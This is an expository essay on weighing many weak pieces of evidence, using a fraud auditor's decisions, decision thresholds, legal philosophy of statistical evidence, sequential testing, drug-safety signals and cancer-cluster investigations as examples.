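Piccione and Rubinstein tested three versions of the problem on students in New York and Norwich, with 91 to 97 people answering each. The students read that "a very small proportion" had the trait, so the researchers accepted a range of high answers as correct, but only 1% to 3% of students gave one. Between 20% and 27% averaged the two figures, and only about a fifth gave an answer higher than both. The researchers didn't pay students for accuracy, and they make no claim about how common each method is elsewhere.

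Someone who averages 70% and 20% gets 45%, so a second positive test lowers her estimate. She is treating 20% as a low number, although it is 20 times the base rate. In another version, the base rate was 20%, so test B added no information and the correct answer was 70%. Only 17% of students gave that answer, and some of them may have just picked the larger number.

Piccione and Rubinstein call these signals weak, but ratios of 231 and 25 are far stronger than any on the auditor's list. Averaging would mislead her even more. Each of her 26 patterns alone gives a probability of 1.2%, so their average is also 1.2%.

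Averaging several colleagues' judgements of an invoice helps when they all work from the same facts. If each colleague has found a different independent fact, the auditor should add the weights of the facts instead.

Averaging would also explain the dilution effect, which the psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described in 1981. They found that people make less extreme predictions from a telling detail about a person when they also read irrelevant ones. A forged signature worth 10 decibans is still worth 10 after the auditor learns three irrelevant facts about the supplier, but if she averages all four, she gets 2.5. Dilution may also occur because people assume that nobody would mention a fact unless it mattered. An auditor can avoid dilution by giving irrelevant facts a weight of zero and adding the weights.

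### Many weak arguments or one strong one

Relying on many weak arguments protects a conclusion against any single mistake. Suppose every argument has a 10% chance of being worthless. An auditor with one argument worth 20.6 decibans has a 10% chance of having no case. If she instead has 26 independent arguments worth 0.8 decibans each, she should expect two or three to fail. If three do, the other 23 still raise her estimate of the probability of fraud from 1% to 40%.

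The protection disappears if one mistake can affect all the arguments. Suppose 5% of honest suppliers use a billing program that produces all 26 patterns as often as fraud does. The patterns are independent among other honest suppliers, so their combined ratio there is 114. Averaging over both groups, the effective ratio is

114 / (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 114) = about 17

This raises the probability from 1% to only about 15%. The ratio can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20, so no number of more patterns of the same kind could raise the probability above 17%.

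Her own judgement can also bias every ratio in the same direction. If she treats each ratio of 1.2 as 1.27, as people did on average in the card experiments, the 26 small errors add up to 6.4 decibans and raise her estimate from the correct 54% to 83%.

In the forum post *Strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu argues that everyday life offers much stronger evidence than people realise. He puts the prior odds that a stranger has his name at one in a million. After he introduces himself, he thinks most people would accept a bet at 20 to 1 that the name is on his driving licence. His one-sentence introduction would then have a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or 73 decibans. An auditor who spends a week collecting 26 faint patterns may therefore be wasting her time if a call to the warehouse could establish whether the goods arrived.

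Some readers of the post thought the figure was far too simple. Marcello Herreshoff replied that huge ratios mostly make an unlikely claim likely enough to deserve attention, and that getting from there to near certainty is harder. If one person in a thousand carries a perfectly forged driving licence, inspecting a licence can't make anyone more than 99.9% sure of the holder's name. Satvik Beri, who works in data science, wrote that people become overconfident by "applying lots of small pieces of information while discounting the correlations between them".

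Beri's objection is more serious for auditors, because they can rarely measure those correlations. The codebreakers knew how often letters matched by chance, had thousands of real messages to count, and soon learned from the Bombe when an answer was wrong. An auditor without those advantages will usually gain more from one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the invoice, such as a delivery record, than from ten more patterns in the invoice's layout.

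### Keeping an evidence ledger

Turing's tally for the man who died in bed listed the prior, the weight of each fact and the total. An auditor's ledger also needs to show where each ratio came from and how it overlaps with the entries above it. This invented example is for an invoice from a supplier in its first year, where the base rate of fraud is 3%:

| Pattern | Source of the rates | Ratio alone | Overlap | Ratio counted | Decibans |
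|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round amount | Last year's invoices: 60% v 50% | 1.2 | None known | 1.2 | +0.8 |
| Unbroken invoice numbers | Fraud file and 200 honest invoices: 60% v 45% | 1.33 | New firms have few customers, and the base rate already allows for that | 1.1 | +0.4 |
| Arrived at a weekend | Two other companies' audits and own records: 22% v 20% | 1.1 | None known | 1.1 | +0.4 |
| Colleague finds it suspicious | Guess | 1.5 | He saw only the three patterns above | 1 | 0 |
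| Delivery note attached | Last year's invoices: 40% v 50% | 0.8 | None known | 0.8 | −1.0 |

The counted ratios multiply to 1.16, which raises the probability of fraud from 3% to about 3.5%. If she had ignored the overlaps, she would have reached 6.1%. If she had also left out the delivery note because it pointed the other way, she would have reached 7.5%.

For each new entry, she should ask how often the pattern appears among honest invoices that already show the patterns above it, and the same for fraudulent ones. She will often have to guess. It helps to look for a shared source, such as two colleagues who read the same file, or a shared cause, such as the supplier being small. If she can't tell how much two patterns overlap, she can calculate the total twice, once counting both in full and once counting only the stronger one.

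The ledger should include every pattern she looked for, with a negative weight for each informative pattern that was missing. It should also show which ratios are guesses. If most of the total comes from guesses, she can recalculate it with every guess moved halfway towards zero decibans, because the same habit of overestimating may have inflated them all.

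## Deciding whether to ignore, investigate or act

Once the auditor has a probability of fraud, she can pay the invoice, refuse it, or check it first. Her best choice depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose refusing a fraudulent invoice saves the company £90, and refusing an honest one costs £10 in late fees and apologies. Checking whether the company has a record of the delivery costs 40p of a clerk's time. The record is missing for 90% of fraudulent invoices and 5% of honest ones.

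With these invented figures, she should pay without checking when the probability of fraud is below about 1.1%, check when it is between 1.1% and 49%, and refuse without checking when it is higher. A round amount raises the probability from 1% to 1.2%, which is just enough to justify the check but far too little to justify refusing to pay.

### The action threshold

Suppose first that she has no way to check. If p is the probability of fraud, refusing gains £90 with probability p and loses £10 with probability 1 − p. The average gain is

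90p − 10(1 − p) = 100p − 10

which is above zero when p is above 10%. This is her action threshold. In general, if acting on a true case gains b and acting on a false one loses l, the threshold is

l / (l + b)

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold as 1 / (1 + b/l), which shows that only the ratio of the gain (b) to the loss (l) matters. Both amounts are measured against doing nothing and should include the cost of acting. If refusing an invoice takes £2 of staff time, the gain falls to £88, the loss rises to £12 and the threshold becomes 12%.

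Doctors' thresholds for treatment vary widely. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors seldom use the formula, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones they act on. One possible reason for the gap is that people don't weigh harms and benefits equally. If the auditor thinks that treating an honest supplier as a cheat is twice as bad as the £10 suggests, she should enter £20, which raises her threshold to 18%. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same harm in both the probability and the stakes. An auditor does this if she rates fraud as more probable because a mistake on a large invoice would be expensive.

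### When a check is worth its cost

If she checks, and refuses only when the delivery record is missing, she gains £90 on 90% of fraudulent invoices, loses £10 on 5% of honest ones and spends 40p every time. Her average gain is

0.9 × 90p − 0.05 × 10(1 − p) − 0.4 = 81.5p − 0.9

This is above zero when p is above 0.9/81.5, or 1.1%, which is the testing threshold. Checking is better than refusing outright when 81.5p − 0.9 is greater than 100p − 10, which means p is below 9.1/18.5, or 49%. Above 49%, the expected loss from fraudulent invoices that the check misses is greater than the expected gain from honest invoices that it clears.

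For a test that costs c, catches a share s of true cases and wrongly flags a share f of false ones, the two thresholds are

lower: (f × l + c) / (f × l + s × b)

upper: ((1 − f) × l − c) / ((1 − f) × l + (1 − s) × b)

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived both thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Kohn's *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (2009) sets out the algebra line by line. Böttcher and Felder note in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (2025) that Peirce used the same formula in 1884, without the cost of the test, to calculate the average profit from predicting tornadoes. He had no upper threshold because he considered only places where tornadoes were unlikely.

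This table gives the auditor's average gain per invoice, compared with paying without a check:

| Probability of fraud | Refuse at once | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −£9.00 | −£0.09 | Pay |
| 1.2% | −£8.80 | +£0.08 | Check |
| 10% | £0 | +£7.25 | Check |
| 30% | +£20.00 | +£23.55 | Check |
| 60% | +£50.00 | +£48.00 | Refuse |

The check is most valuable at the action threshold, where she would otherwise have no reason to prefer paying to refusing. If she skips it by mistake at 1.2%, she loses only about 8p on average, and if she checks an invoice by mistake at 1%, she loses 9p. Refusing the invoice because of its round amount would lose £8.80, about a hundred times as much.

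She therefore doesn't need to know exactly how strong the pattern is. If round amounts appear on 55% of honest invoices instead of 50%, the probability of fraud is 1.09%, just below the testing threshold, and checking loses about a penny. She should spend more of her time on the base rate. For the new cleaning firm, she had two defensible estimates of the probability of fraud after allowing for the round amount, 0.6% and 3.6%. Checking loses 40p if the first is right and gains £2.03 if the second is, so she should check if she can't choose between them.

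A missing delivery record has a likelihood ratio of 18, which raises the probability from 1.2% to about 18%. That is above her 10% action threshold, so she would refuse the invoice. If the clerk finds the record, the probability falls to 0.13% and she pays. If the initial probability were below about 0.6%, even a missing record would leave it under the threshold. She would pay the invoice regardless of what the clerk found, so the check would be useless even if it were free. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes the same point about medical tests, which are useful only if the result is likely to change what the doctor does.

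*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies both thresholds to feverish patients in rural Burkina Faso. The researchers estimated the probability of malaria for each age group and season, then recommended the test only where that probability lay between the thresholds. An auditor can do the same for each type of supplier instead of repeating the calculation for every invoice.

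### Why free evidence is worth having

A test's value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by choosing after she sees the result. Suppose the auditor has 10,000 round-amount invoices, 1.2% of them fraudulent:

| Delivery record | Fraudulent | Honest | Total gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 108 | 494 | +£4,780 |
| Present | 12 | 9,386 | −£92,780 |
| All invoices | 120 | 9,880 | −£88,000 |

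Without the records, she has to treat all the invoices alike, so her best option is to pay them all. With the records, she can refuse the 602 in the first row and pay the rest, which gains £4,780. The information is therefore worth about 48p per invoice, or about 8p after she pays 40p for each check.

Good proved in 1967 that free information can never make a person's expected result worse. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Write g(j, k) for the contribution that choice j makes to the expected gain through the cases where the test gives result k. Someone who chooses without looking has to pick one j for every k, while someone who looks can pick the best j for each k. Since

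sum over k of [max over j of g(j, k)] ≥ max over j of [sum over k of g(j, k)]

looking is at least as good. The two sides are equal only if some single choice is best whatever the result. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

The proof also gives the value of a weak pattern. Checking all 10,000 invoices in the original pile, 1% of which are fraudulent, would lose £850. Checking only the 5,010 with round amounts would gain about £380, so noticing round amounts is worth nearly 4p per invoice. If only 0.5% of the invoices were fraudulent, a round amount would raise the probability of fraud to 0.6%. The auditor would then pay whether or not the amount was round, so the pattern alone would be worth nothing.

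The pattern might still be worth recording. Five independent patterns of that strength would raise a probability of 0.5% past the testing threshold, but the auditor can combine them only if she remembers them all. The forum post *Update more slowly!* advises people who don't need to decide yet to file evidence away as unclear, because they tend to seize on the first explanation they think of. A commenter objected that updating too little is as much an error as updating too much. The auditor can follow the advice and meet the objection by writing down the ratio without acting on it.

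Ahmed and Salow explain the conditions of Good's proof in *Don't Look Now*. The evidence must be free, meaning that looking costs no money, takes no time and forgoes no other opportunities. Looking must also not affect the events that the choice depends on, and the person must update correctly and then make the best choice. The paper cites work by Geanakoplos showing that the result can fail for people who process information badly, for instance through forgetfulness or wishful thinking.

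Base-rate neglect can have this effect too. If an auditor gives the prior Benjamin's average weight of 0.61 at each update, two independent patterns with likelihood ratios of 1.2 each raise her estimate from 1% to about 20%. If she can't check the invoice, she refuses it. The correct probability is 1.4%, at which refusing loses £8.57 on average, so she would have done better if she had noticed neither pattern.

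Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a stranger exception, in which someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first find out who the novel's villain is. She would enjoy the novel more than the biography only if she doesn't already know the villain.

Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions. A glance shows the hand's position only to within one place, so if it is at 53, the viewer learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she thinks an even number is more likely, though the true number is odd. If the hand is at an even number, she is misled the other way. She can pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the number is odd, or the same for one worth $1 if it is even. She should buy neither before looking, but after looking she will buy the losing ticket every time.

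A viewer who knew that her glance had left exactly 52, 53 and 54 as possible positions could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that she can't tell exactly which positions the glance has ruled out. Whether she can depends on a disputed account of perception, so the example is a weaker reason to avoid free evidence than the ordinary errors people make when they update.

### Rules that are almost always right

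Someone who acts on every pattern will act on nearly everyone. If an auditor looks for ten independent patterns that each appear on half of honest invoices, only about one honest invoice in a thousand will show none of them. If she refuses all 10,000 invoices with round amounts, she catches the 120 frauds among them but also turns away 9,880 honest suppliers, and the company loses £88,000.

The opposite mistake looks more respectable because it usually gives the right answer. The blogger Scott Alexander imagines a security guard at a pillow shop who occasionally hears a noise. Whenever he checks, it is the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but Alexander argues that the shop could replace him with a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it.

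The guard's rule is right 99.9% of the time, but whether he should check a noise also depends on the cost of checking and how much catching a robber would save. Suppose one noise in a thousand is a robber and getting up costs £1 of his time. If catching a robber saves £5,000, each check saves £5 on average, so he should get up. If it saves only £500 worth of pillows, each check saves 50p on average, so he should stay seated.

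Checking the 10,000 round-amount invoices leaves the company £780 better off, even though it makes the auditor less accurate. If she pays them all without checking, she makes 120 mistakes, all of them payments of fraudulent invoices. If she checks them, she makes 506 mistakes, because she pays 12 fraudulent invoices and refuses 494 honest ones.

In *Rock is Strong*, a reply to Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz defends many of these rules. A guard who ignores the wind will still get up when somebody shouts "Stop! Thief!", so he does more than a rock would. His presence also deters robbers and satisfies the insurers. Mowshowitz doubts that most such rules are close to 99.9% accurate, and thinks a debunker who attacks every odd-sounding medical treatment might be right less than 90% of the time.

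Mowshowitz's defence works for the rule "ignore noises" if an ordinary noise leaves the probability of a robbery below the testing threshold and the guard keeps listening for stronger evidence. He also needs to know what would change his mind, and to revise the rule if robberies become more common or the shop starts selling jewellery. A former lifeguard who commented on the post estimated that there was about a 1 in 100,000 chance of someone drowning during any one glance at the pool, but thought that a lifeguard who was right only 99.999% of the time would have let at least one child die.

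Mowshowitz also points out that some warnings do more harm than good. If a forecaster's hurricane warnings are right only 2% of the time and the town cancels every voyage after each one, the town may be better off without them. Good's proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that people respond to information in the best way. An auditor whose company reports every missing delivery record to the police, whatever the probability of fraud, might have a good reason not to look for missing records.

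Incentives can lead people to follow a sensible rule without looking at the evidence. In another of Alexander's stories, a queen asks experts to watch a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. She punishes those who raise false alarms and promotes those who always say it won't erupt, until nobody is really watching. Mowshowitz suggests she reward justified warnings even when no eruption follows, work out how often alarms should occur, and become suspicious if there are too few. The auditor's manager needs the same advice. Of the 602 invoices the auditor refuses after a check, 494 (82%) are honest. If he reprimands her for each of those, she will learn to pay every invoice.

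Alexander also worries that someone who consults several experts may count the same rule several times, as if each expert had separate evidence.

### Acting against a person

If the only consequences are late fees and apologies, the auditor can act whenever the probability is high enough. Many people think a high probability isn't enough to justify blaming or punishing somebody.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, gives two examples. In the first, a taxi swerves at Mrs Smith at night, and her legs are broken in the resulting crash. She can't see its colour, but six in ten of the taxis in town that night belong to Red Cab. In a civil case she has to show only that her claim is more probable than not, and 60% seems to meet that standard. In the second, Tice and Simonson independently try to kill the same man. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and a single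 pellet kills him. That pellet is 95% likely to be Tice's. In a survey that Thomson cites, over two thirds of judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 95% or lower. Yet most people are uncomfortable with holding Red Cab liable, and Thomson expects them to be as uncomfortable with convicting Tice of murder.

Raising the threshold doesn't remove the discomfort. Thomson compares the cases to a lottery in which a man has bought five of 100 tickets. His friend can be 95% sure that he will lose but doesn't know that he will. If more tickets were sold to other people, the probability of his losing would rise, but his friend still wouldn't know.

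Thomson thinks that these cases lack evidence with the right causal connection to what happened. A witness's report that the taxi looked red has this connection, because the taxi's being red would explain what the witness saw. Evidence that Red Cab's drivers had a drunken party that evening has it too, because the party would explain the crash. Statistics can also qualify. If the racial makeup of an employer's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the employer's rejection of a particular applicant. According to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Thomson concludes that a verdict shouldn't be correct just by luck.

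Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, explain the difference by asking what a court would have decided if the accusation were false. Suppose a bus causes harm, and the evidence that it belonged to the Blue Bus Company is either a witness who is right 70% of the time or the fact that the company owns 70% of local buses. If another company's bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably have said so, and the court would have decided differently. The ownership figures would have been the same, so a court relying on them would have made the same decision. Enoch et al. call a belief sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false.

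They then argue that courts shouldn't care about this for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children to live under. One convicts only on sensitive evidence, and the other is less respectable philosophically but convicts fewer innocent people. They think preferring the first would be a kind of fetishism.

Enoch and colleagues justify the law's caution by its effect on incentives. Suppose 990 of 1,000 people at a stadium didn't pay, and a court would convict John, one of the 1,000, on that figure alone. Buying a ticket wouldn't protect him from conviction, so the law would give him no reason to buy one. In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, they repeat that only the incentive argument, not the one about knowledge, justifies conclusions about the law of evidence.

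Michael Pardo argues that safety should matter in law instead. A belief is safe, roughly, if it could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their own account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*.

The philosopher Lara Buchak separates believing something from giving it a high probability. Suppose someone stole a phone from a room with only Jake and Barbara in it, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The probability that Jake did it is about 91%. Buchak thinks the owner can accept this figure but shouldn't blame Jake, because blame requires belief, and a statistic about men isn't the right kind of evidence for believing that he did it.

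Some philosophers also hold that the morally worse a mistake would be, the more evidence a person needs before she may believe something. They call this moral encroachment. On this view, the woman who took John Hope Franklin for a club attendant needed more evidence than usual because a mistake would insult him.

Thomson's essay suggests a reply. She agrees that the more someone stands to lose by relying on a claim, the surer a speaker must be before saying "I know". But she thinks this affects whether the speaker may acceptably say so, not whether the speaker knows. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) adds that even if some reasons for belief have nothing to do with accuracy, they don't straightforwardly show that statistics are not enough to establish legal responsibility.

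The auditor accounts for the stakes in l and b. If she also lowered her probability of guilt because an accusation would be serious, she would count the harm twice. Suppose that accusing an innocent supplier of a crime is 19 times as bad as accusing a guilty one is good. Her threshold for an accusation is then 95%. A missing delivery record, with a likelihood ratio of 18, could justify an accusation only if her probability was above 51% before she considered it. She needs a better test before she accuses anyone. Until then, she can refuse or delay the payment, which has a lower threshold.

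Thomson's cases suggest that she also needs a different kind of evidence. The base rate for new suppliers would be the same whether or not this supplier was honest. Fraud may cause round amounts, if fraudsters invent their figures, but half of honest invoices are also for round amounts. The delivery record is better on both counts, because it would have a 95% chance of clearing an honest supplier.

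### When to hold back from investigating

Most of these objections don't apply to a check that could clear somebody. Asking people in the stadium to show their tickets makes the outcome depend on whether each of them paid, unlike convicting them on attendance figures. A cluster of deaths on one nurse's shifts may justify reviewing the medical records long before it justifies an accusation. Enoch and colleagues accept that statistics can make an action rational, such as avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a poor record.

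But an investigation can harm the people under suspicion, and the auditor should include that harm in its cost. A clerk who looks up the company's own delivery records doesn't trouble anyone outside the company. If the check instead meant questioning the supplier, and this caused the supplier £1 worth of trouble, the cost would rise from 40p to £1.40 and the testing threshold from 1.1% to 2.3%. A round amount would then no longer justify the check.

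How she chooses whom to check matters as well. Suppose her records showed a fraud rate of 1.2% for suppliers whose owners were of one nationality, and 1% for everyone else. The arithmetic is the same as for round amounts. But honest owners of that nationality could not avoid the extra checks through good conduct, and would face them again from every company that used the same figures.

Schurz discusses this apparent conflict between using all of one's evidence and political demands not to discriminate in *The requirement of total evidence*. Good's proof doesn't resolve the conflict, because the proof counts only the gains and losses that the decision-maker includes. Checking 10,000 invoices from these suppliers would gain the company £780, but it would also single out 9,880 honest invoices by the nationality of the suppliers' owners. If the auditor thinks that checking an honest invoice for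 this reason does more than about 8p of harm, she should leave nationality out of her rule.

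## Running the investigation

A round amount may justify a check, but the auditor still has to decide which one. She should choose a check whose result will probably differ depending on whether the invoice is fraudulent. A missing delivery record multiplies the odds of fraud by 18, a change large enough for anyone to notice.

### Choosing the next observation

Before the codebreakers used Banburismus, Turing calculated how much weight of evidence it would give on average. Good credits him with recognising this average, the expected weight of evidence, as a measure of how good an experiment's design is. If H is true, it is

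sum over the possible results of P(result | H) × log [P(result | H) / P(result | not-H)]

A missing delivery record adds 12.6 decibans of evidence for fraud, and finding the record subtracts 9.8. Since 90% of fraudulent invoices have no record, checking for the record on a fraudulent invoice adds 0.9 × 12.6 − 0.1 × 9.8, or about 10.3 decibans on average. The table compares this with two other checks. One is whether the supplier's bank account belongs to an employee, which we assume is true for 5% of fraudulent invoices and one honest invoice in 10,000.

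| Check | Strongest ratio for fraud | Expected decibans for fraud, if fraudulent | Expected decibans for honesty, if honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round amount | 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Employee's bank account | 500 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Delivery record | 18 | 10.3 | 8.7 |

A matching bank account would be the most striking finding, but the auditor will rarely see one. Even if the bank account check cost 10p and the delivery check 40p, the delivery check would give, on average, over twice as many decibans per penny on a fraudulent invoice.

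Turing also remarked that the expected weight of evidence for a true hypothesis is never negative, so if the investigator's probabilities are right, a check won't mislead her on average.

### Writing the predictions down first

Before she asks the clerk, the auditor should write down what she expects to find if the invoice is fraudulent and what she expects if it is honest. Otherwise she can explain away any result. If the record is missing, she might blame a careless warehouse, and if it is there, she might decide that somebody forged it. She can allow for carelessness and forgery in her percentages, but she has to do it before she knows the answer.

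She also needs to test a pattern on invoices other than the ones where she found it. Suppose she searches 20 fraudulent invoices for 100 independent features, each of which appears on half of all invoices, fraudulent or not. By chance, the most common feature will probably appear on 15 or 16 of the 20, suggesting a likelihood ratio of 1.5 or 1.6. On 20 new fraudulent invoices, the same feature will appear about ten times, and the ratio will be about 1.

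If she has only one file, she can split it at random before she starts, search one half, and test what she finds on the other. She then enters the ratio from the second half in her ledger.

### Wald's sequential test

An auditor who checks invoices one at a time has to decide when to stop. If she runs a significance test at the 5% level after every invoice and stops as soon as the result is significant, she will accuse far more than 5% of honest suppliers. Sequential analysis avoids this by setting the stopping rule in advance. According to I. J. Good, Turing was one of its independent inventors. Abraham Wald published the standard version in the 1940s.

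Wald's test multiplies the likelihood ratios as the results come in and stops when the product reaches either of two limits. Let α be the acceptable chance of accepting H when it is false, and β the acceptable chance of rejecting H when it is true. The limits are

accept H when the ratio reaches (1 − β) / α

reject H when the ratio falls to β / (1 − α)

With both error rates at 5%, the limits are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, or 12.8 decibans in either direction.

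Any series of results that ends at the upper limit is at least 19 times as probable if H is true as if it is false. So if H is false, the auditor will accept it at most 1 time in 19 (5.3%), however long she continues. The same argument works for the lower limit.

Suppose she suspects a supplier of billing for work it never did. If it does, 30% of its invoices will have no delivery record, and if it is honest, 5% will have none. Each missing record has a ratio of 6 (+7.8 decibans), and each record she finds has a ratio of 0.70/0.95, or 0.74 (−1.3 decibans). She can turn the limits into a table and do without the arithmetic:

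| Missing records so far | Conclude false billing if the latest was missing by invoice | Conclude honest if she reaches invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | – | 17 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 10 | 31 |
| 4 | 17 | 38 |

If the first ten invoices all have records, she stops and clears the supplier. If two of the first four have none, she stops and concludes that the supplier is billing falsely. On average, the test will need about 10 invoices for a dishonest supplier and 14 for an honest one. A test with a fixed number of invoices would need 24 to keep both error rates below 5%. The sequential test's error rates are below 5%, at about 3% for honest suppliers and 4.5% for dishonest ones, because the last result usually takes the total a little past the limit.

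Wald's limits leave out the base rate. If 3% of suppliers bill falsely, a ratio of 19 raises the probability to only 37%. That may justify a full audit, but to be 95% sure, the auditor has to set the upper limit at 19 × 97/3, or about 614.

### Signals in drug safety

Drug regulators have to pick out real side effects from many weak patterns. They call information a "signal" if it suggests a new link between a medicine and a harmful event, or a new aspect of a known link, and deserves investigation. Signals can come from doctors' and patients' reports, monitoring systems or published research, according to *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*.

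One common method compares how often an event appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all the others. Suppose 6 of a new drug's 200 reports mention liver injury, compared with 1% of reports for other drugs. At that 1% rate, the expected number is 2. The proportional reporting ratio is 3% divided by 1%, or 3. The liver injury reports meet a commonly used set of thresholds, which *Osilodrostat Safety Profile* applies to one drug using the American reporting database. The thresholds are more than two cases, a ratio above 2 and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far a count is from what chance would produce) above 4.

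Ratios based on very few reports can be enormous by accident. The World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala deals with this by adding half a report to both the observed and the expected number, much as BeerAdvocate added imaginary reviews to each beer:

| Observed reports | Expected reports | Raw ratio | Ratio after adding half to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 2.6 |
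| 60 | 20 | 3 | 3.0 |

When analysts know how many people took a medicine, they can compare the number of reported cases of a disease with the number they would expect without the medicine. Suppose a million people receive a vaccine, and 20 in 100,000 people normally develop a disease each year. About 23 of the million would develop it by coincidence in the six weeks after vaccination. Thirty reports in that period would give an observed-to-expected ratio of about 1.3.

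Makers of COVID-19 vaccines ran many such comparisons. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* reports that some ratios were above 1, but that further assessment did not confirm that vaccination had caused any of those events. The signals that the European Medicines Agency's safety committee identified in 2021, including a rare combination of blood clots and a low platelet count, came from ordinary surveillance, mainly individual case reports. Individual reports may work better for a condition like that because it is so rare without a vaccine that even a few cases are strong evidence, which is not true of a common disease.

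In the European Union, a signal goes through several more steps before a drug's label is changed. *Signal management and risk minimization strategy* describes how one member of the safety committee, or a lead country, first decides whether to confirm the signal. The committee then sets the signal's priority according to the possible effect on patients, and assesses it with any further data from the manufacturer. It may decide to do nothing for now, ask for more information or change the product information. A "confirmed" signal is therefore only one that deserves assessment, and the drug may turn out not to cause the suspected harm.

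### Cancer clusters

Investigations of local cancer clusters have a much worse record. American health agencies may receive 1,000 to 2,000 inquiries about suspected disease clusters in a year, mostly about cancer. They settle many by telephone, often because the cases are of unrelated cancers or the residents are old. Goodman, Naiman and colleagues (2012), in *Cancer clusters in the USA*, reviewed the formal investigations that had produced public reports since 1990:

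| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Investigations | 428 |
| Types of cancer that worried residents | 567 |
| Confirmed increases | 72 (13%) |
| Possible links to a suspected exposure | 3 |
| Clear causes | 1 |

The only cluster with a clear cause was in the Charleston area of South Carolina, where cancer of the lining of the lung was four times as common as expected from the state average. Twelve of the 19 patients had worked at the naval shipyard. Doctors already knew that shipyard workers exposed to asbestos had a higher risk of this cancer, so the investigation found nothing new about its causes.

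The other two links were between childhood leukaemia and pollution. In Woburn, Massachusetts, children whose mothers might have drunk contaminated water during pregnancy had 8.3 times the odds of leukaemia, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 95. In Toms River, New Jersey, researchers found an association in girls but not boys. Some of their odds ratios for leukaemia were significantly high, others were significantly low, and most were close to 1. Nobody has confirmed either result elsewhere.

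Turing's criterion helps explain why these investigations so rarely succeed. Suppose a town would normally have four cases of a cancer over the next few years. If a chemical has quadrupled the risk, counting the new cases should give about 44 decibans of evidence; if it has doubled the risk, about 7; and if it has raised the risk by 20%, only about 0.3. Counting cases in a small town can therefore reveal a disaster like asbestos, but even a careful count can't reveal a modest hazard.

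Goodman and colleagues attribute much of the failure to how the investigations begin. Residents notice some cases, and investigators then choose the boundary, period and suspected chemical to fit them. In one analysis of 85 cancers by county in Minnesota, about 1,500 apparent clusters were statistically significant. The suspected exposures are often as vague as "chemicals from a landfill". They recommend testing specific diseases, such as one type of brain tumour, against measurable exposures.

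More money probably wouldn't help much, since states that could afford deeper investigations reached firm conclusions no more often than the rest. But finding a cause may not be an investigation's only aim, as *Cancer Cluster Investigations*, a 2014 review, points out. Some agencies use the opportunity to teach people about smoking and cancer screening, and a community's fears can grow if officials don't respond. An agency that wants to reassure people, though, should tell them at the start how rarely investigations find a cause.

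### Paracetamol in pregnancy and autism

On 22 September 2025, the FDA, the US drug regulator, began changing the label of paracetamol (acetaminophen, sold in the US as Tylenol) to reflect evidence that taking it in pregnancy "may be associated" with autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children. The FDA acknowledged that nobody had established a causal relationship and that some studies had contrary findings. In *FDA Addresses Acetaminophen Controversy*, its commissioner, Makary (2025), asked doctors to consider minimising the drug's use for routine low-grade fevers. President Trump went further and advised pregnant women not to take it.

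The association is small. In the largest study, of 2.48 million Swedish children, those whose mothers had used paracetamol in pregnancy were about 5% more likely to have an autism diagnosis. Some smaller studies that measured the drug in blood from the umbilical cord or in a baby's first stool found stronger associations. *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Reassurance Amidst Uncertainty* (2026) warns that these studies were too small and that their participants may have been unrepresentative.

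A 5% higher risk is not a likelihood ratio of 1.05. The Swedish study was so large that chance is an unlikely explanation for even a 5% difference. But women take paracetamol for fevers, infections and pain, and any of these, or genes that make a mother more prone to them, might also be connected with autism. If so, the association would appear even if the drug were harmless, so finding it again is only weak evidence that the drug causes autism.

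This also weakens the argument from the number of studies. Consultant360's *Federal Officials Plan Label Change on the Risk of Acetaminophen Use* reported that federal officials cited a review by researchers at Mount Sinai and Harvard. The review covered 46 studies, most of which found positive associations, according to *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*. If the same differences between mothers affected most of those studies, their results are not independent, so their weights can't simply be added.

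#### Comparing siblings

Comparing siblings can separate the two explanations, because siblings share a mother, many genes and usually a home. If the drug causes autism, a child exposed to it should have a higher risk than an unexposed sibling. If the association comes from differences between families, the siblings' risks should be about the same.

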